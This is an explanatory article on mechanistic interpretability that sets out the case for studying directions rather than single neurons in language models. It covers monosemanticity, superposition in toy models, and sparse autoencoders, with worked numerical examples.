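# Why interpretability research turned from neurons to directions: the monosemanticity argument and its evidence

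## Neurons, directions and the claim about monosemanticity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Researchers study a trained network, usually a language model, to try to find out which internal quantities carry information from the input to the output and what each one represents. They first have to choose a unit of analysis. For much of the history of deep learning, researchers usually chose whole layers or single neurons. A neuron is one number inside the network that rises and falls as the input changes. From about 2023, many researchers moved to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons treated as one unit.

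A common explanation for the move from neurons to directions is that directions are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept a person can name, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives this explanation in a diagram caption, which attributes the recent popularity of mediators such as non-basis-aligned directions to "their monosemanticity". A mediator is an internal unit through which the input affects the output, and a direction is non-basis-aligned when it does not lie along any single neuron's axis.

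Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the survey in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. They kept the caption's clause about monosemanticity word for word and changed only the example, which now reads "arbitrary directions in activation space". The caption presents monosemanticity as a property of directions, but in the main text of both versions they are more careful and describe a line of work that "aims to" identify directions corresponding to monosemantic concepts.

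### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new lists from the earlier ones. An activation vector is the list for one token at one point in the network. A vector of *n* numbers is a point in a space with *n* axes. A neuron is one of those axes, and its activation is the point's coordinate along that axis.

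A direction combines the coordinates. Mueller and colleagues define it as

d = α · h_i + β · h_j + … + b

where h_i and h_j are the activations of individual neurons, α and β are weights that stay the same for every input, and b is an optional constant. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and some input produces the vector (3, 4). A direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 then has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a direction with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the value 0. A neuron is itself a direction, the one with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on every other.

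The same two-neuron layer shows how a neuron can mix concepts. Suppose the network represents "this text is in French" by moving the vector along (0.6, 0.8), and "this text is about football" by moving it along (0.8, −0.6). A recipe in French might give (3, 4), and a football match report in English (4, −3). The first neuron is strongly active on both, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron would see it respond to two unrelated topics. The two directions separate the topics perfectly.

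This invented layer has exactly as many features (properties of the input that the network represents) as neurons. A network may also store more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Neurons that mix concepts do not prove superposition, because a network may have a perfectly interpretable set of axes that don't line up with its neurons. Neel Nanda makes this point in a glossary entry that appears in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

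The weights α and β are not part of the network, so a researcher has to find them, usually by training a second model. This model might be a classifier that learns to detect a chosen concept, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. The units that an SAE learns are called SAE features. An SAE feature's activation is not strictly a weighted sum, because the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, but Mueller and colleagues still count the feature as a direction.

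### Three places where studies find "neurons"

Interpretability studies use the word "neuron" for coordinates of at least three different vectors in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the MLP transforms the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, which gives the MLP activations. A second matrix projects these back down to the width of the residual stream to give the MLP output, which the network adds to the running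 sum.

| Vector | Typical width | Does the architecture give it a privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | About four times the residual stream | Yes |
| MLP output | Same as the residual stream | No |
| Residual stream | Hundreds of coordinates in small models, up to tens of thousands in large ones | No, though training can partly create one |

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats specially. One can test for it by rotating the axes. Everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix (apart from a normalisation step that matters little here). One could therefore rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into the neighbouring matrices, and the model would compute exactly the same function in different coordinates. So the residual stream has no privileged basis, and neither does the MLP output, which goes straight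 into the stream.

The MLP activations fail this test because of the nonlinearity. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes matter to the computation, which gives some reason to expect training to line features up with them.

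In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for these privileged axes. They warn that a privileged basis is necessary for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but does not guarantee that features will align with it. Mueller and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any single coordinate of the output of a layer, MLP or attention block. They acknowledge that this hides differences between locations.

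Comparing learned directions with individual coordinates is a harder test of the directions in the MLP activations than in the residual stream. A residual stream coordinate is, in theory, no more meaningful than a random direction, so it is an arbitrary baseline. The coordinates of the MLP activations are neurons, which are more likely to be interpretable than random directions.

The coordinates of the residual stream are less arbitrary in practice than the theory predicts. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should equal 3 if the axes are arbitrary. The measured values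 were far higher, but fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation. Experiments ruled out layer normalisation and the rounding of numbers as causes. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each parameter separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation by showing that a small language model had no privileged basis in its residual stream when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. These findings do not show that the unusual coordinates stand for nameable concepts.

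### Mediators and the indirect effect

The survey's vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out which intermediate steps carry an effect from a cause to an outcome. In a neural network the cause is the input *x*, the outcome is some measure *m* of the output (such as the probability of a particular word), and a mediator *z* is an internal unit in between. The size of its role is its indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

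IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

The researcher runs the model on *x*, lets the mediator take its natural value z1, and records *m*. The researcher then repeats the run with the mediator set to another value, z2, and records *m* again. The "do" marks a value that the researcher imposed. For example, suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.2 when a researcher sets one direction to the value it has on a harmless request. That direction's indirect effect is 0.7.

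The replacement value can come from a different input, an average over many inputs, or a constant such as zero. This choice can change which components appear important. The sign is a convention, and one of the survey's diagrams shows the subtraction in the opposite order.

The survey also uses refusal to show why mediators matter. A model may refuse a request because it has represented the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. Only the first kind of refusal is likely to generalise safely. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that has a large indirect effect on refusal and responds both to toxic language and to mentions of demographic groups. The researcher knows where the effect passes through the network but still cannot tell which explanation is correct. This is the practical argument for seeking mediators that each respond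 to one concept.

Mueller and colleagues sort the candidates by how finely they divide the network:

- full layers, and the output vectors of whole MLP or attention blocks
- attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block that each move information between tokens
- single neurons, and sets of neurons
- non-basis-aligned subspaces, which span several dimensions
- non-basis-aligned directions, which have one dimension
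- non-linear mediators, such as a feature that a model encodes in the length of a vector whatever its direction.

A large indirect effect can explain nothing about how a model produces its behavior. For example, all information passes through a layer's output, so if a researcher replaces the entire output with its values from another input, the model behaves exactly as if it had received that input. This is the largest effect possible, but it doesn't show how the model computed the result.

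### Monosemantic and polysemantic as matters of degree

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept a person can name, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a polysemantic MLP neuron in a small one-layer transformer. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Few units fit either definition exactly, and the paper treats monosemanticity as a matter of degree. It uses two measures: specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the unit is active, and sensitivity, which is how often the unit is active when the concept is present.

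Bricken and colleagues' best-documented case is an SAE feature for Arabic script. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the model's 512 MLP neurons, and scored tokens automatically for how likely they were to be Arabic script. Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, roughly 600 times its base rate. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. The feature is therefore wrong about one time in five if every non-zero activation counts, but almost perfectly monosemantic if only strong activations do. Bricken and colleagues favour the second reading because larger activations have larger effects on the output. They can make a strong case for this in a one-layer model, but admit that the argument is looser for deeper models.

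The same feature does less well on sensitivity. It misses some occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script feature is active instead. When the model's tokeniser splits one Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically responds only to the second. Over 40 million tokens, its correlation with the automatic score is 0.74, a figure that reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

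Specificity is the more important measure for polysemanticity. A unit active on only a tenth of Arabic text, and on nothing else, would still be monosemantic. But it would be a poor guide to how the model handles Arabic, because the model would process most Arabic text without it. A high monosemanticity score can therefore accompany an incomplete explanation.

Specificity is harder to measure for abstract concepts, because no simple character test can tell whether a passage is "about" something. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating examples per feature matched a proposed description. As with the Arabic feature, stronger activations were more specific. The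 examples that most strongly activated a Golden Gate Bridge feature essentially all referred to the bridge, while weaker activations included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that weak activation may express low confidence, that the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, and that their description of the feature may be slightly wrong. They found sensitivity harder than specificity to quantify at scale.

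Neither measure settles what counts as one concept, so someone has to decide. Templeton and colleagues describe a "transit infrastructure" feature that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This could be one fairly abstract concept or a loose collection. The same ambiguity can make a neuron look monosemantic. In the one-layer model, the neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A reader could call it polysemantic, since it mixes Russian with Korean, or monosemantic for "text that is not in English". Whether a unit counts as monosemantic therefore depends on the description someone has chosen for it, and a comparison between neurons and directions is fair only if both get descriptions of similar breadth.

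### What "arbitrary directions" can mean

The published caption can be read to mean that every direction in activation space is monosemantic, which cannot be right. Each neuron's axis is a direction, so every neuron would also be monosemantic, and there would be no reason to turn from neurons to directions. Most other directions are not monosemantic either. For example, a direction halfway between one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences will in general pick up some of both.

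"Any direction" is best read as meaning that any direction may be a candidate feature. Bricken and colleagues use the phrase this way when they break an activation vector down into features "which can be any direction". Their method can choose directions off the neuron axes, and it keeps a finite set of them. The claim about monosemanticity is therefore about directions that some procedure has selected, and its truth may depend on the procedure.

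### Four claims in one sentence

Even on the sensible reading, the survey's sentence combines several claims that need different evidence:

1. **Existence.** Some monosemantic directions lie off the neuron axes.
2. **Comparison.** Learned directions are, in general, more monosemantic than neurons.
3. **Usefulness.** Monosemantic units make better mediators.
4. **Motive.** Researchers adopted directions because of their monosemanticity.

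The Arabic-script feature is strong evidence for the existence claim, which needs only one good example. Bricken and colleagues checked that the feature was not just an unusually clean neuron. They found only one neuron whose 20 most activating examples included any Arabic script, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would not have noticed this feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked it because it was easy to analyse, but that doesn't weaken a claim that such directions exist.

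Bricken and colleagues call the comparison between directions and neurons the most important claim of their paper. The claim is about typical units, so testing it requires samples of both that nobody chose for their clarity, and a way to score them. Mueller and colleagues write that features from well-trained autoencoders are typically easier to interpret than neurons, but scoring is difficult because, as they also note, it is not yet clear whether anyone can measure human understandability reliably. Researchers also have to specify which neurons a result covers, for the reasons given above about privileged bases.

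A monosemantic unit is not necessarily a useful one, because a unit can track a concept without influencing the output. An autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations, so in principle its features could reflect patterns in the training text that the rest of the model doesn't use. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. This shows that the feature is a mediator, but not that monosemantic units are better mediators, as the argument claims. Mueller and colleagues propose four standards for comparing mediators. A good mediator should explain the behaviour with few parts (sparsity), hold across a wide range of inputs (generality), explain little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity), and match what the original model computes (faithfulness). Monosemanticity bears most directly on selectivity.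 A learned direction could do well on selectivity and still do badly on faithfulness, since its weights come from outside the model.

The claim about motive is historical. Researchers may have switched from neurons to directions because they believed directions were more monosemantic, even if that belief turns out to be false. They may also have had other reasons, such as wanting better control over a model's behaviour. The relevant evidence is what researchers wrote when they made the switch, since experiments on networks cannot show why they made it.

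## Theory and toy models: how features can lie between neurons

The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer transformer draws on 27 MLP neurons and matches none of them. The best-known explanation for features like this is superposition. Elhage and colleagues developed it in 2022 with toy models, networks so small that a researcher can choose all the features in advance and see exactly how training stored them.

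### Two hypotheses about how networks store features

The theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts. Activations break down into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have the values f1, f2, f3 … on some input, the activation vector is

h = f1 · d1 + f2 · d2 + f3 · d3 + …

where d1 is the direction for feature 1. The values can depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the last step, from the values to the activation vector, has to be linear.

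Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features as directions because most of their computation consists of matrix multiplication. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step, whereas decoding a non-linear format would take extra layers. They don't rule out non-linear formats, but they suspect that these are inefficient.

Features are hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a neuron of its own. Counting any function of the input as a feature would be too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". It would be too narrow to count only properties that people understand, since a network might use one that nobody has a name for. Under the paper's definition, a feature that lies between the neurons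 of a small network would have its own neuron in a large enough one.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also store more features than they have dimensions. A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can fit grows exponentially with *m* if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too.

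Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features along directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

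d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three vectors to store amounts of red, green and blue as a point in a plane. Writing out the sum for h gives the value of each neuron:

neuron 1 = f1 − f2/2 − f3/2

neuron 2 = (√3/2) · (f2 − f3)

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, even though feature 1 lies exactly along its axis. Neuron 2 responds to two of them, so both neurons are polysemantic. A researcher who sees only that neuron 1 is at −1/2 cannot tell whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active. Both neurons can take negative values, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream or the MLP output rather than MLP activations just after a ReLU, which cannot be negative.

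A simple decoder can recover the features. It projects h onto each of the three directions, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, and then applies a ReLU to each result. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the projections are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. The ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, giving 0, 1 and 0, which are exactly the original feature values. This works for any single feature at any strength.

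| Active features (each at 1) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Decoded values of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder gives each active feature half its true value. A more elaborate decoder could still recover the true values if at most two features are ever active and none is negative, because only one combination of features then produces the vector (0.5, 0.87). When all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

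Whether features count as stored therefore depends on which inputs occur and which decoder is used to recover them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of superposition, which it takes from Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

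They use two features that point in opposite directions along a single axis to show how much the decoder matters. If each feature is independently on with probability *p*, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 99% when each feature is on 1% of the time. So a network may store a concept even if a linear classifier detects it poorly.

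### What the toy models did

In the example above, someone chose the directions by hand. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such an arrangement unprompted. They generated inputs with *n* features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild them:

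h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants. When b is zero, this is the decoder from the three-feature example. Training adjusted W and b to reduce the squared error Σ I_i (f_i − f̂_i)², where the weight I_i is the importance of feature *i*. The network could leave out features that did not fit.

With five features in two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three when the features were dense (usually active). When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased. A version of the network without the ReLU always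 kept the five most important features and never used superposition.

The ReLU makes this difference because it changes what interference costs. Elhage and colleagues break the loss of the linear version into two parts, a penalty for each feature that the network leaves out and a penalty for each overlap between features:

L ~ Σ I_i (1 − |d_i|²)² + Σ I_j (d_i · d_j)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Take the three-feature example with every importance set to 1. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles costs 1. Keeping all three at full length costs 1.5, since there are six ordered pairs and each contributes (−1/2)² = 1/4. Shortening the three directions can bring this down to 1 but no lower, so a linear network gains nothing from the third feature. With a ReLU and only one feature active at a time, negative overlaps cost nothing,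 and all three features fit for free.

Sparsity matters because sharing causes errors when features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is independently on, at strength 1, with probability *p*. The simple decoder makes a squared error of 1/2 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. A network that stored two features perfectly and always guessed the average for the third would have an expected error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower expected error whenever *p* is below one third. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.0165 with sharing and 0.09 without it. At p = 0.01, it is about 65 times smaller with sharing.

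Other toy models have different thresholds. Shi and colleagues report one that Scherlis and colleagues (2022) derived for a model with a quadratic loss. In that model, sharing dimensions is optimal for some features only if their kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) is above 3. A feature that is either on or off, and usually off, meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time.

The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. They calculated the lowest loss for each option and confirmed that the optimum jumps between them instead of changing gradually. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI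 replicated parts of this work, and the Redwood group found that the boundaries between the outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions.

### The geometry of shared dimensions

Elhage and colleagues then trained larger toy models, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. This fraction is the squared length of the feature's direction, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature directions onto it. In the three-feature example the fraction is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, as expected when three features share two dimensions equally.

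The fractions in the trained models clustered at a few values, and each value matched a geometric shape:

- 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions)
- 2/3 for a triangle
- 1/2 for a pair of opposites
- 2/5 for a pentagon
- 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions).

Placing two features in opposite directions worked so well that the models did it over a wide range of sparsity. Correlations between features changed the arrangement. The models placed features that tended to occur together at right angles, where they could not interfere, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

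Elhage and colleagues found these shapes almost "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that they were partly a quirk of the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since explained all the shapes seen earlier within that model. It proves that once the features use up all of the available capacity, they divide into groups that occupy separate subspaces. Within each subspace, they form a tight frame, a set of directions that covers the subspace evenly. The triangle is a tight frame because, for any vector of length 1 in the plane, the squares of its projections onto d1, d2 and d3 add up to 1.5.

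*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes the stages leading up to this by *r*, the number of features a toy model effectively represents. While *r* is no larger than *m*, the directions can stay at right angles. When *r* is between *m* and *n*, some directions must overlap and the model still loses some features. When *r* equals *n*, the model represents all the features. The five-feature network went through all three stages, storing two, four and then five features.

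Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over from toy models to real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but they are much less certain that geometric arrangements such as pentagons will.

### Toy models with a privileged basis

The hidden layer in these models has no nonlinearity, so, like the residual stream, it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also studied models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wf), which gives it a privileged basis, as MLP activations have.

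In one experiment, models with ten features and five hidden neurons were trained 1,000 times at each level of sparsity, and the model with the lowest loss was examined. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons stayed monosemantic and the other two together encoded three more features. Below about 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. Below about 4%, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

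Toy Models of Superposition acknowledges a weakness in this model. Rebuilding the input does not require a hidden ReLU, so the network learns to bypass it where possible. A second task, computing the absolute value of each feature, removed the problem. If features do not share neurons, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were active at least 30% of the time, and all of them were highly polysemantic when features were active 0.1% of the time. The network was therefore computing with features in superposition as well as storing them.

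At intermediate levels, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weak activations would come from a mix of features. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in the neurons of real language models.

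Whether training finds shared computation of this kind depends on the task and the loss. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over one task, in which a network with 50 hidden neurons must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the network's advantage disappeared without this mixing.

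Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on clean targets. With a squared-error loss, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Language models are not trained with either loss, so we can't tell from this dispute which solution they reach.

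Computing with many features also takes more neurons than storing them. A layer of width *m* can represent a number of on/off features that grows exponentially with *m*, as long as only a few are on at once. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to perform any task in a family of logical operations on pairs of features. They found that such a network can produce at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. A network that specialises in one task may do better.

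### Sparse autoencoders as the inverse problem

In a toy model, the researcher knows the features, and the network learns directions for them. With a real language model, the researcher has only the activation vectors and has to work out both the directions and the value of each feature on each input. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning or sparse coding. Without sparsity, the researcher couldn't tell which features produced a vector, because infinitely many combinations of the directions can add up to it.

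Bricken and colleagues approach it with a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each SAE feature from the activation vector:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (h − b) + c_i)

The decoder uses these values to rebuild the vector:

ĥ = b + f1 · d1 + f2 · d2 + …

Here e_i is a list of encoder weights, c_i is a constant for each SAE feature, and b is a constant vector that the two parts share. Each d_i has length 1. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

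loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · (f1 + f2 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which is just their sum because they are never negative. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

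Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion MLP activation vectors from their one-layer model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 SAE features, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty can lead an autoencoder away from the neuron axes. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, so that h = (−1/2, √3/2). A dictionary made of d1, d2 and d3 rebuilds this vector with one SAE feature at 1, for a penalty of 1 (times λ). A dictionary made of the neuron axes can also rebuild it perfectly if it has units for both the positive and negative side of each axis, but it needs two units, at 1/2 and √3/2, for a penalty of about 1.37. Feature 3 gives the same result, and feature 1 has a penalty of 1 in both dictionaries because it lies on an axis. If the three features are equally common and never occur together, the average penalty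 is 1 for the feature directions and about 1.24 for the neurons.

The advantage of the feature directions depends on sparsity. When features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, the feature directions require two units at 1, for a penalty of 2, while the penalty for the neuron axes is only 1.37. If every pair is equally common and the three features never all occur together, the average penalty for the neuron axes stays at 1.24 however common pairs are. The feature directions have a lower average penalty only if fewer than about 24% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two.

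The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. With only feature 2 active at 1, the loss is (1 − f2)² + λ · f2, which is lowest at f2 = 1 − λ/2. The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, adding a fourth direction that points to (1/2, √3/2) reduces the penalty for that pair from 2λ to λ. The autoencoder would then have a unit for "1 and 2 together", which is not one of the three features that produced the data.

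Even with exactly the right directions, the encoder in an autoencoder of this kind cannot read all the pairs correctly. For the unit for feature 1 to equal 1 whenever feature 1 is on, whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is also on, its weights would have to be at right angles to both d2 and d3. In a plane, this is only possible if the weights are all zero, and such a unit cannot detect any feature.

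Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Their encoder is much like an MLP layer, so it should recover roughly the features that the network can access.

### When features can be recovered

Recovering features involves two separate problems: finding their directions, and reading their values once the directions are known. Most of what mathematicians have proved is about reading the values.

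Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy-model decoder, ReLU(WᵀWf + b), for features that are either 0 or 1, and require only that it identify which features are on. They prove that some choice of b makes this work for every combination of up to *k* active features if and only if every feature meets one condition. The sum of the feature's *k* largest positive overlaps with other features, plus the sizes of its *k* − 1 largest negative overlaps, must be less than the squared length of the feature's own direction.

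In the three-feature example, each feature has two negative overlaps of size 1/2 and no positive overlaps. For k = 2 the total is 1/2, which is less than 1, so the decoder can always identify one or two active features. For k = 3 the total is exactly 1 and the test fails. Both results agree with the table above. These results depend on the features being either on or off. If feature 1 is at 1 and feature 2 is at only 0.3, the projection onto d2 is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the ReLU removes feature 2.

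In larger layers, the number of active features a decoder can identify depends on whether it must handle every combination of features or only nearly all of them. For *n* well-spread directions in *m* dimensions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the decoder can identify any combination of up to roughly √m active features. If features switch on at random, it can identify up to roughly m/log n of them with high probability. In one example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees recovery of any 3 active features, but the same decoder also correctly identifies a particular set of 6.

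Other decoders need different widths. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A method that solves for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs only about k · log(n/k), if the directions are suitable. Directions can be well spread and still be unsuitable. The triangle spreads three directions as far apart as possible, but they cancel when all three features are equally active.

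Finding unknown directions is harder, and the results are more mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a guarantee by Chen and colleagues (2025) that one variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the optimal solutions for the autoencoders they analysed match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that several dictionaries can fit the same objective equally well. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations accurately without finding the features that produced them.

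Together, the favourable results require each feature to have a single direction (not all features do), only a few features to be active at once, and every combination of features that occurs to be distinguishable from the others. The autoencoder can find the directions only if its objective is also lowest at the true features. Researchers can check all of this in a toy model, but they can check very little of it directly in a language model because they don't know the features.

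### Other reasons why a neuron may be polysemantic

Superposition is one of several causes of polysemantic neurons. Studying directions instead of neurons would help with only some of the other causes.

One is rotation, as in the two-neuron layer with features for French and football. Their directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), are at right angles, so the features do not interfere and there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues describe polysemanticity in such cases as a property of the coordinate system, since rotating the axes removes it without losing information. Studying directions instead of neurons is therefore the ideal remedy for this kind of polysemanticity.

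Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would also favor those directions, because they lower its sparsity penalty. The French feature at strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty if the SAE represents it along its own direction, and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 if it uses the neuron axes. Off-axis SAE features are therefore not evidence of superposition. To show superposition, a researcher would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

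Another cause of polysemantic neurons is the loss the network trains on. Bricken and colleagues discovered this when they tried to prevent superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, in some models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons remained polysemantic.

They explain the result with a layer that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and equals the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token). With no neuron, the best guess is a probability of 1/4 for each token, and the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

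Suppose the neuron is on only for A. The network then predicts correctly whenever A occurs, so those inputs add nothing to the loss. On the other three quarters of inputs, it must spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, so the average loss is (3/4) · ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is instead on for both A and B, it always narrows the prediction to two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron is better because it divides the inputs evenly and so carries more information.

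The result depends on the loss and on how often each feature occurs. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, both neurons have a loss of 1/2. This is one reason Bricken and colleagues think an autoencoder, which trains on squared error, can avoid the problem. With cross-entropy, if A made up half of the inputs and the other three features a sixth each, the neuron for A alone would have a loss of about 0.55, against 0.61 for the neuron that combines A and B. Bricken and colleagues still believe, based on this reasoning and their experiments, that cross-entropy generally favours representing more features polysemantically over representing fewer cleanly.

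Looking for directions instead of neurons does not help with this kind of polysemanticity. The neuron has the same value for A as for B, so the layer no longer contains the information to distinguish them, and no autoencoder could recover them as separate features from these activations.

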